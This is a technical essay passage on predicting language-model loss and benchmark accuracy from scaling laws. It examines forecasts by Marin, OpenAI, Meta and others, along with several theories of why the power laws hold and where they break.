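Hall says Delphi's scaling laws can predict the loss of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, but that figure comes from one run. If the errors from extrapolating this far were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1%, a single forecast would still land within 0.2% of the result about 16% of the time.

Delphi includes six other runs beyond the pilot range, three with different random seeds at 10²¹ FLOP and three at 10²². *Meta Models* (2026) compares the Marin team's forecast with all seven large runs and gives a mean error of 0.0182 nats. If the 0.2% refers to the same loss, and that loss was between 2 and 3 nats, the largest run missed by at most 0.006 nats. The other six must then have missed by about 0.02 nats on average, more than three times as much, although they were closer to the pilots. Errors normally grow with distance,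 so chance probably contributed to the accuracy of the most distant forecast. Marin trained the 10²³ FLOP model with only one seed, and a second seed might have ended further from the forecast.

An average error of 0.02 nats is still very good. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about that much between random seeds, so a forecast for a single run can hardly do better consistently. When *Meta Models* fits Hoffmann and colleagues' two-variable law to the same 81 pilot runs, its forecasts for the seven large runs miss by 0.149 nats on average, eight times the Marin team's error. Because the data were identical, the choice of formula and fitting method determined whether the forecast was useful.

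*Meta Models* also reports a method that seems to beat Marin's. It corrects the errors of the fitted two-variable law with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. The mean error on the seven runs falls to 0.0093 nats, half that of the pre-registered forecast. On the 10²³ FLOP run, however, the corrected forecast misses by 0.032 nats, at least five times Marin's likely error there. The results had also been public for months when the paper appeared in October 2026. Its forecasts were therefore tested on held-out data, whereas Marin made its forecasts before the results were known.

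Marin's forecasts would have been less accurate with a shorter range of pilot runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) refits Delphi's laws to only the smallest models, using one seed at each of ten compute budgets, and predicts the loss of the larger ones. It measures loss on benchmark material, in bits per byte, and finds that the forecast from compute becomes inaccurate once enough of the larger models are left out of the fit. Marin also used Delphi to forecast benchmark scores, which are more sensitive to such errors.

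All this criticism is possible because Marin released the checkpoints and the data behind its graphs. Nobody outside OpenAI can redo the GPT-4 forecast.

### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

Delphi's models are dense, meaning every parameter is active for every token. Marin then switched to mixtures of experts and had to fit new curves. Hall puts the advantage of the first large mixture over the Delphi recipe at a factor of 6.7 in theory and 3.6 on the processors the team used. A forecast from Delphi's constants would have badly underestimated that model.

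| Run | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's target | 25 billion | 25 billion | 600 billion | 10²³ | within 0.2% of forecast |
| First large mixture | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 10²³ | within 1% of forecast |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | within 1% of target loss |
| 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | finished 5 November 2026 |

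Marin pre-registered a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), a short Backlist item based on a post by Liang, reports that the team made this forecast before the launch and that the final loss was lower. Hall said the result was within 1% of the forecast, which puts the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25. This is a looser match than Delphi's, but it shows that the approach can still work after a large change of architecture if the team fits new pilots.

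Snowball is weaker evidence. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it also came within 1% of its target with no loss spikes, but the team changed its data mixture and increased its context length during the run. Its data also included more code, which is easier to predict, so its training loss can't be compared with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

The 535-billion-parameter run began in August 2026 and used about 25 times the compute of the first large mixture and about 21 times that of Snowball. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. The forecast is based on runs 300 times smaller, which implies pilots of roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Marin posted the forecast publicly on GitHub and streamed the training loss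 live.

In early September, a few weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the loss was matching the team's predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced. Dial's graph of the whole run marks several changes, including an update to the data mixture, a planned second phase of data, and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once.

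These changes make the forecast harder to judge. Open Athena had said at the start that the team would keep improving the model, so the forecast should count as a lower bound on performance, or an upper bound on loss. A final loss above the forecast would show that something went wrong, but any loss below it would be consistent with the announcement. Nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the improvements and how much from an error in the curve. To separate the two, Marin would have to train the model again with the original recipe, which the forecast was meant to make unnecessary. It would take less compute to run new pilots whenever the recipe changes and publish a revised forecast before the effect of the change is visible.

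Dial was more worried about failures that no curve would reveal. In the month before launch, the team ran many tests on the new hardware and found several faults. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the weights of the output layer collapse. In a small model, raising the learning rate of the embedding table by only 20% raised the largest spike in the training signal from about 6 times the signal's median size to about 60 times. Leaving out a small penalty on the size of the output scores did no visible harm at first but made the loss diverge in heavily over-trained runs. A scaling law fitted to successful pilots predicts the target run's loss if that run succeeds, but it doesn't estimate how likely the run is to succeed.

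### Forecasts nobody hears about

A team whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it, and a company can keep it secret. This could make published forecasts look much more accurate than forecasts are overall. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2%, and teams publish only the forecasts that miss by less than 1%. They would publish about 38% of their forecasts, with an average error of 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for all forecasts.

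Nobody knows how many failed forecasts went unpublished, so the size of this bias in the real record is unknown. Pre-registration reduces it, because readers can see when a public forecast has no reported result. Marin's list of experiments also includes disappointing ones, such as three tests of adding reformatted articles late in training, none of which produced a major improvement. The list is still incomplete, because it includes only experiments with at least one run or report, and people then edit it by hand.

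Teams also choose which recipes to forecast. Dial argues that a pre-registered forecast is meaningful only if the team has worked on it and trusts the architecture to scale predictably. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models had been stable, but that evidence would not have applied to a 535-billion-parameter model with a very different design, so Dial wanted a correspondingly larger benefit from any large change. This caution is sensible when spending a large grant of compute, but it means that the published errors come from modest extensions of tested designs, and a team with a new architecture should expect larger errors.

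Saying that a run "beat" its forecast can also hide an error, because a loss lower than predicted means the curve was wrong, even though the model is better than expected. On the invented curve at x = 100,000, lowering the predicted loss by 1% takes about 1.7 times the compute. A team that makes its forecasts cautious so that its runs will beat them may overestimate the compute it needs or reject a recipe that would have been good enough. Forecasters should count errors in both directions and report the sign, because a series of errors in the same direction suggests a fault in the method.

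Even an unbiased record of accurate forecasts would not show whether the forecasts led to better decisions. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that researchers had tested methods for choosing training data either by training one impressive large model on the chosen data or by accurately predicting the performance of a few large models. Neither test showed how models trained on the rejected data would have performed. A forecast error of 1% could easily reverse the choice between two datasets if their losses would differ by 0.5%, but not if they would differ by 5%. Finding out how small the error has to be requires training comparable models on many datasets, including the ones the forecast ranks low.

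Marin has reported outcomes for three target runs of about 10²³ FLOP, all trained by one team with related methods. Three outcomes are too few to calculate a 90% interval from past errors. GPT-4 is the only public case with an extrapolation factor of 10,000, and its forecast error has not been published.

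## Why the power law holds and where it stops

Premise 3 is that the curve through the pilot runs still holds at the target's scale. The record of past forecasts gives some reason to believe this. An explanation of why loss follows a power law would give a stronger reason, because a team could use it to work out what sets the exponent and at what scale to expect the law to fail. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, whatever its molecules are. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules, and the same theory explains why it fails in dense gases. Nobody has derived the language-model laws as completely, but several partial derivations exist.

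### Approximating a function on a manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. They assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a smooth surface inside a much larger space. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it is its intrinsic dimension, d. The network has to approximate the right prediction at every point, and more parameters let it divide the manifold into smaller cells. The exponent then follows in four steps:

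1. If the cells have sides of length s, there are about s^(−d) of them. The number of cells grows in proportion to the parameters, N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. Within each cell, the network's output is roughly linear. A smooth function departs from a linear piece by an amount proportional to s².
3. Excess loss grows as the square of that departure, or s⁴.
4. Excess loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), and the parameter exponent is 4/d.

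Halving the side of every d-dimensional cell takes 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 50, that is about 10¹⁵ times as many, so the curve could stay smooth over a huge range of model sizes while the resolution changes only modestly.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the network's last hidden layer, and it matched the exponents well. The match was poor for language, where Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension of a GPT-type model was at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, because the derivation gives only an upper bound on the loss, and a network may learn a function with simple structure faster. But with d at 90 or more, the theory rules out very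 little, because it requires only that the exponent exceed some number no larger than 0.044.

Even this comparison probably overstates how well the theory matches the data, because the derivation concerns excess loss (the loss above an irreducible floor), while the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor in their fit and got an exponent of 0.34, which would imply a dimension of only about 12.

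### Many small skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain how average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. It assumes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, and that the network has either learned a given piece or not. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law.

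A short sum shows how separate jumps can produce a smooth curve. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed for a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of tokens (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), and a model without it pays one extra nat on those tokens. Each fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). After a model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss is:

(1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2)) + (1/(n+2) − 1/(n+3)) + … = 1/(n+1)

The excess loss is 0.1 nats after 9 skills, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999, and these points lie almost on a straight line on log-log axes. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on the tokens that need it, but lowers the average excess loss only from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

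If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(a+1)), a network that has learned the n most common skills has an excess loss roughly proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the parameter exponent is a. If a network needs some fixed number of examples to learn a skill, n grows only as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the number of training examples, and the data exponent is a/(a+1).

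Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each task abruptly, and different tasks at different scales, while the average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data has the right structure, but it doesn't show that language has that structure.

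The evidence from language models is mixed. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. They also grouped tokens by how each would change the network's parameters in training, and treated the groups as skills. The sizes of the groups roughly followed the power law that the theory predicts from the measured parameter exponent, a result they call tentative. But that exponent, 0.083, came from a fit that had no floor and omitted the largest model, which was off the trend. The exponent nearly doubles with the floor that Barkeshli and colleagues added, so the agreement may be accidental.

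The predicted relation between the two exponents also fits poorly. Under this theory, the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. The re-estimated Chinchilla constants have a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts parameter exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

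### Predicting an exponent from the text

One theory does predict an exponent before anyone fits a loss curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives the data exponent from two properties of the text:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−β). An estimate of that correlation from D tokens has a random error of about D^(−1/2).
2. Beyond some distance, the correlation is smaller than the error, so a model cannot tell it from chance. This distance, the model's useful reach, grows as D^(1/(2β)).
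3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the excess loss is proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185 (standard error 0.013). Ten times as much text should extend the reach by a factor of 3.7 and cut the excess loss by 35%. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 (standard error 0.025). Small Transformers trained on samples of increasing size had losses consistent with both predictions.

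This is the best quantitative success of any of these theories, but it is of limited use for planning a large run. Measuring γ still requires training a model and recording its loss at different context lengths. The theory covers runs limited only by data, whereas a budget forecast needs the compute exponent. In the experiments, context improved predictions only over a few tens of tokens, while large models now process more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. If the theory is right, the data exponent should change once a model is trained on enough text to use correlations over longer distances.

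### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data has no power-law structure. They generated walks on a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next node. In this data, neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and correlations fade exponentially with distance. The excess loss still fell as a power of both the number of parameters and the amount of data, with average exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75.

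A power law in the amount of data, D, is unsurprising here. A program that simply counted how often each node follows another would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because its estimates become more precise with more samples. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. But it would give an exponent of 1, not 0.75, and it does not explain the power law in parameters.

The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not, which is hard for the skills theory to explain. If each possible step on the graph counts as a skill, the skills are almost equally common, so a network should learn them at about the same time. Zhao and Ren show that with a finite number of features, each learned as soon as it appears, the loss eventually falls exponentially. The theory based on the statistics of text cannot explain the graph result either, because it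 assumes that correlations fade as a power of distance. Barkeshli and colleagues think the manifold theory does not apply, because the walks consist of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold. This objection is weaker, because Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in the network's internal activity.

The statistics of language affect the slope, even if a power law could arise without them. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer Transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity. The average parameter exponent was 0.98 for text generated from word-pair frequencies, 0.55 for text from a one-layer Transformer, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer Transformer and real web text. Several mechanisms may each produce a power law, and we cannot tell which one is at work from a straight line alone.

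The power law may hold partly because of how people train networks. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often could represent a better solution but fail to learn it. They suggest that the power law in parameters might disappear if models of every size were trained with the best possible algorithm and settings. If so, a better optimiser could change the exponent, and a team that adopts one should fit a new curve.

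### Where Kaplan's laws contradict each other

Even without a theory, a team can sometimes find a limit by comparing its fitted laws. In Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, the number of training tokens grows with compute only as C^0.26. Their data law then allows loss to fall no faster than about C^(−0.025), but their compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.050). The two lines cross near 10²⁴ FLOP, where the model would have about a trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one law must fail by then, although neither bent in the measured range.

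The rounded constants printed in the paper put the crossing near 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times further out. Developers have since trained models with far more compute than either figure. The contradiction resulted largely from the recipe. If the number of tokens grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the data law allows loss to fall as C^(−0.0475), and the two lines are almost parallel.

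### Running out of new text

Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe needs ten times as many tokens for every hundredfold increase in compute, but the supply of text is finite. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 15 trillion tokens of English web text and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. The $270 million target run described earlier uses 20 trillion tokens, so it would go through that collection more than five times. Developers can add code, books and other languages, but they also want to repeat their best text more often than the rest.

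Liu and colleagues trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures that favoured high-quality text. In the most selective mixture, the best 5% of the collection supplied 80% of the training tokens, so each model saw that text about 16 times. An ordinary power law fitted these runs well but underestimated the loss of larger models. The amount of repetition was the same at every size, so repeating data equally often in pilot runs is not enough to correct the forecast. Liu and colleagues proposed a different law, in which each further pass over a document adds exponentially less information, at a rate that depends on model size. For new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. These errors can't be compared with errors in predicting ordinary loss, because they calculated their "loss" from accuracy on five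 benchmarks.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the two-variable law but discount repeated tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is now the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated ones, and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a new one. In models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, η fell as repetition increased, so the total benefit of repetition levelled off, and it levelled off sooner for larger models. At 20 new tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition is worth at most about four extra copies of the data for a 600-million-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the limit is about one and a half copies, although this extrapolates well beyond the model sizes tested.

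Repeating text can also make a model worse by causing it to overfit. *Practical Scaling Laws* accounts for this with a term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. With a fixed collection of text, the lowest loss a model can reach then falls as the model gets larger, up to a point, and rises after that. A team that keeps increasing compute after its text runs out should therefore expect loss to level off above the original floor or even rise, though this would not show up in pilot runs with plenty of new text.

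### A bend beyond the last pilot

The curve could also bend for reasons unrelated to repetition. Caballero and colleagues proposed a broken power law, in which the exponent changes at one or more points. Each break adds three constants to the formula, which set where the exponent changes, by how much and how gradually.

A break in a power law can be hard to detect. In an invented example, loss follows L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), where x is compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying the excess loss (the part above 1.7) by (1 + (x/10,000)²)^0.025 leaves the exponent at 0.15 well below x = 10,000 but lowers it to 0.10 well above.

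| x | Loss without the break | Loss with the break | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (largest pilot) | 2.232 | 2.232 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 1.967 | 1.999 | 0.033 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.834 | 1.889 | 0.055 |

In the largest pilot run, the break in the power law changes the loss by less than a hundredth of the variation between random seeds, so no realistic amount of repetition or careful fitting would reveal it. At 10,000 times that compute, the model performs only as well as the unbroken law predicts for a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

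The manifold theory gives one reason this might happen. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the manifold could be very thin in some directions, like a pancake. Small models could ignore the thin directions, but beyond a certain size a model could improve only by resolving them too. The effective dimension would then rise and the exponent would fall.

### Does a long record make it a law?

The relation has already held over many powers of ten, which is some evidence that it will not break just beyond the latest data. That evidence gives less assurance the further the line is extended, as a rough calculation shows. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law covers eight powers of ten without a break. If breaks are equally likely in every power of ten of compute, and every possible rate of breaks is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of extending the line by another m powers without a break is 8/(8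 + m). That is 89% for a factor of 10, 76% for a factor of 300 and 67% for a factor of 10,000.

Those eight powers of ten are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because later researchers replaced Kaplan and colleagues' exponents even though the lines had fitted well across the whole range. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the constants of their best fits changed with the range of runs they included, even in the Chinchilla data. This supports the objection that a fitted curve describes a local regularity. Zhao likewise warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without providing a complete causal mechanism.

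A forecast needs the curve to hold only for the next two or three powers of ten, not universally, with the same recipe and enough new text. Forecasts such as Delphi's are direct evidence that it can. The theories currently add little to that evidence, because each either fails to match the exponents measured for language or has passed only small tests. They are more useful as warnings about when past forecasts stop being a guide. A team whose target run will be the first to repeat its best data many times, or to use a new optimiser, has no comparable past forecasts and needs new pilot runs.

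## From predicted loss to a predicted benchmark score

Predicting capability from a loss forecast depends on premise 4, which requires a known function from loss to capability. Capability here means a model's success rate on a stated task under stated conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists scores of 86.4% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with no worked examples. Changing the conditions can change the success rate greatly. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will solve it 65% of the time if it has ten independent attempts and needs only one success.

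A large gain in one capability can leave the average loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.90. The loss on those tokens falls by 1.28 nats, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0001 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the variation between random seeds is more than 150 times as large as this fall in average loss. Most forecasters therefore use the loss on the benchmark itself instead of the loss on text.

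### The two-step forecast

The task loss, T, is −ln p averaged over the benchmark's questions, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Forecasters often divide it by the length of the answer so that long answers don't dominate. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the task loss of every pilot run and fit a power law with a floor, T(C) = E + A · C^(−α). The constants are specific to the benchmark.
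2. Collect models for which both the task loss and the accuracy are known, and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to them: accuracy = b + (c − b)/(1 + e^(k(T − T₀))).
3. Put the target's compute into the first curve, and put the resulting task loss into the second.

In the sigmoid, b is the accuracy of random guessing and c is the ceiling, which may be below 100% because some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. T₀ is the task loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and c, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

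The table uses an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%, and the ceiling is set at 95%. The true task loss is T = 0.5 + 2x^(−0.1), with x in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the true sigmoid has k = 10 and T₀ = 1.1. The last column shows how much predicting a task loss 0.03 nats too low would overstate accuracy.

| Compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Error in accuracy (percentage points) |
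|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.50 | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.76 | 25.1% | 0.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.50 | 26.2% | 0.4 |
| 10²² | 1.30 | 33.6% | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 1.13 | 54.4% | 5.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 75.8% | 3.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.90 | 86.7% | 2.0 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 |

The same error in loss makes no visible difference near chance and little difference near the ceiling, but it moves the forecast by 5 points in the middle. At its steepest, this sigmoid turns every 0.01 nats into 1.75 points of accuracy. A forecaster can therefore look very good simply by predicting a benchmark that the target will nearly saturate. (In practice the error in loss also grows with distance from the pilots, so a real forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP would be less safe than the table suggests.)

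The second curve adds its own error. If the team believes T₀ is 1.05 when it is really 1.10, it will predict 46% at 10²³ FLOP, 8 points too low, even if its forecast of the task loss is exact.

### Why soft metrics come first

Suppose the team's pilots run from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. Their task loss falls steadily from 2.50 to 1.50 nats, a clear enough trend to fit a power law, but their accuracy rises only from 25.0% to 26.2%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, so even the largest pilot's score is indistinguishable from guessing.

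Task loss is a soft metric based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, while accuracy is a hard metric that counts each answer as right or wrong. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator computes the probability of each option and treats the most probable one as the model's answer. If the best wrong option has a probability of 0.40, raising the correct one from 0.05 to 0.35 doesn't change accuracy, although the model has improved a great deal. Researchers dispute how many sudden jumps in ability come from scoring rules of this kind, but in small models the soft metric improves long before the hard one does.

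The team can't get the second curve from the soft metric, though, because estimating k, T₀ and the ceiling requires models that score well above chance, and the pilots it can afford may include none. Premise 4 therefore requires separate data as well as a separate formula, and the published forecasts differ mainly in where that data came from.

### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and smaller models

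OpenAI avoided the second curve when it forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval. For each problem, its researchers took the fraction of a model's generated programs that passed the tests, and they averaged the logarithms of these pass rates over a group of problems. They fitted a power law without a floor:

−mean(ln pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

The pilot runs used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered the forecasts before training finished and used only information available before training began.

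A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, and low pass rates are hard to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will produce no success. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no error figures but describes the other forecasts as almost as good. The main exception it names is the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

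The forecast was also of the mean log pass rate, not the average pass rate that people quote. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems averages 50%, and a model with 30% on both averages 30%, but their mean log pass rates are the same. OpenAI therefore could not have derived the 67.0% score on HumanEval from an accurate forecast of mean log pass rate, even if no problems had been omitted. The forecast was still about how often the model writes working programs, which is much closer to capability than its loss on a codebase.

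*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used both steps for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta first related compute to the normalised task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, by fitting a straight line with compute on a logarithmic axis. This is the logarithmic law, not a power law. The pilots stopped at 10²² FLOP and the target used 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of about 3,800. The forecast was slightly below the model's actual accuracy.

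Meta fitted the sigmoid to its older Llama 2 models as well as the pilots. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/45 of the target's compute. But Llama 2 had a different tokeniser and data mixture, so the same task loss might not correspond to the same accuracy in both families. One benchmark is also a weak test. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge a year earlier, so Meta could expect its flagship to score on the flat upper part of the sigmoid, where even a mediocre loss forecast gives a good accuracy forecast.

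*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on eight multiple-choice tasks. The ladder was 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount of data. It was used to predict the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Both were heavily over-trained, at about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, so the first step predicted loss from parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) instead of from compute alone.

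Training the ladder models took about 1% of the compute used for the targets, and the larger target used roughly 190 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. On four of the tasks, the forecasts for both targets came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. These were often the tasks whose scores varied most between checkpoints, so some of the error comes from measuring the target, which a better curve would not remove. Predictions also tended to get worse when Bhagia and colleagues trained fewer ladder models.

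Marin made two-step forecasts for its Delphi models on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The soft metric is the log-probability of each option for MMLU, and bits per byte for HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model has to write out an answer. Marin reports that the hard metrics stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP. All 81 pilots used less compute than that, so they could not have determined the sigmoid on their own. Marin fitted it to a pool of models from outside Delphi.

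Delphi's model cards give a 0.2% error for the loss forecast but no error for any of the three benchmarks, and the loss error is little guide to the benchmark errors. On the invented benchmark, a 0.2% error in the task loss at 10²³ FLOP would change the predicted accuracy by 0.4 points. Using a sigmoid fitted to models trained on different data, with its midpoint off by 0.05 nats, would change it by 8 points.

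### Borrowing from published models

Marin's external pool is an example of observational scaling, in which forecasters use the scores of existing models instead of training new ones. They reduce each model's scores on several benchmarks to one or a few measures of general ability. A common choice is the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Within one family, such as the Llama 2 models, this measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A sigmoid shared by all families then relates general ability to the score on the target benchmark. Some forecasters instead measure ability with ratings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or replace compute with the release date.

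A team whose own pilot models all score at chance can use models that other people trained with thousands of times more compute, and it only has to run the benchmark on them. But nobody controlled the differences between those models. One family may need far less compute than another to reach the same ability because its data is better. Suppose a new recipe is three times as efficient as the families in the pool. On the invented benchmark, a forecaster who places its 10²⁴ FLOP run by compute alone will predict 76% accuracy when the true accuracy is 82%. The team can correct for this only by training some models with the new recipe and measuring where they fall.

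So observational laws are better suited to the second step of a forecast, from general ability to benchmark score, than to the first, from compute to general ability, because the second relation seems likely to vary less between model families. A forecast for a particular run also has to assume that the new model will have the same balance of strengths as the models in the pool. A model trained mostly on code, for example, could have the same general ability as its predecessors but score much higher on HumanEval.

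### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the intermediate loss. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and fitted this law to each benchmark:

−ln Q = A · C^(−α)

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, and equals (measured accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). A score of 40% on a four-option test gives Q = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20. This law's formula resembles OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the average score (the number people quote), while OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates.

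The law gives a straight line when −ln Q is plotted against compute on log-log axes, but accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose Q is 20% at 10²¹ FLOP and α is 0.2. Then −ln Q is 1.61, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.63. Q rises to 36%, 53%, 67% and 77% over the next four powers of ten. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is always steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%, and it approaches 100% slowly. The law has only two constants to fit, whereas the two-step forecast has three for the power law and up to four for the sigmoid.

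Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all at 20 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the accuracy of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also fitted a broken power law with one break for comparison. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for eight of the twelve benchmarks and for all twelve together.

| Benchmark | Task | Simple law | Broken power law |
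|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | science questions | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible ending | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Python programs | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | harder Python programs | 1.5 | 0.7 |
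| All twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The largest error is on GSM8K. The absolute and relative errors imply a score of about 58% there, on a part of the curve where accuracy still rises quickly. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the scores were around 93% and the error was only 0.5 points. Absolute error can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is when scores are low. On LBPP, an error of 1.5 points is about 13% of the score.

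Whether an average error of 2 points is good depends on how much the scores rose. On the invented benchmark, multiplying training compute by 6.7 raises the score by 18 points when starting from 10²³ FLOP, but by only 4 points when starting from 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2-point error would be excellent in the first case but equal to half the improvement in the second.

In a separate comparison over all the benchmarks, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, because the second curve adds its own error to any error carried over from the predicted loss. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The two-step curves also fitted the training runs less closely on average than the direct law did (R-squared of 0.94 and 0.97, against 0.99), so a better second curve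 might have closed some of the gap.

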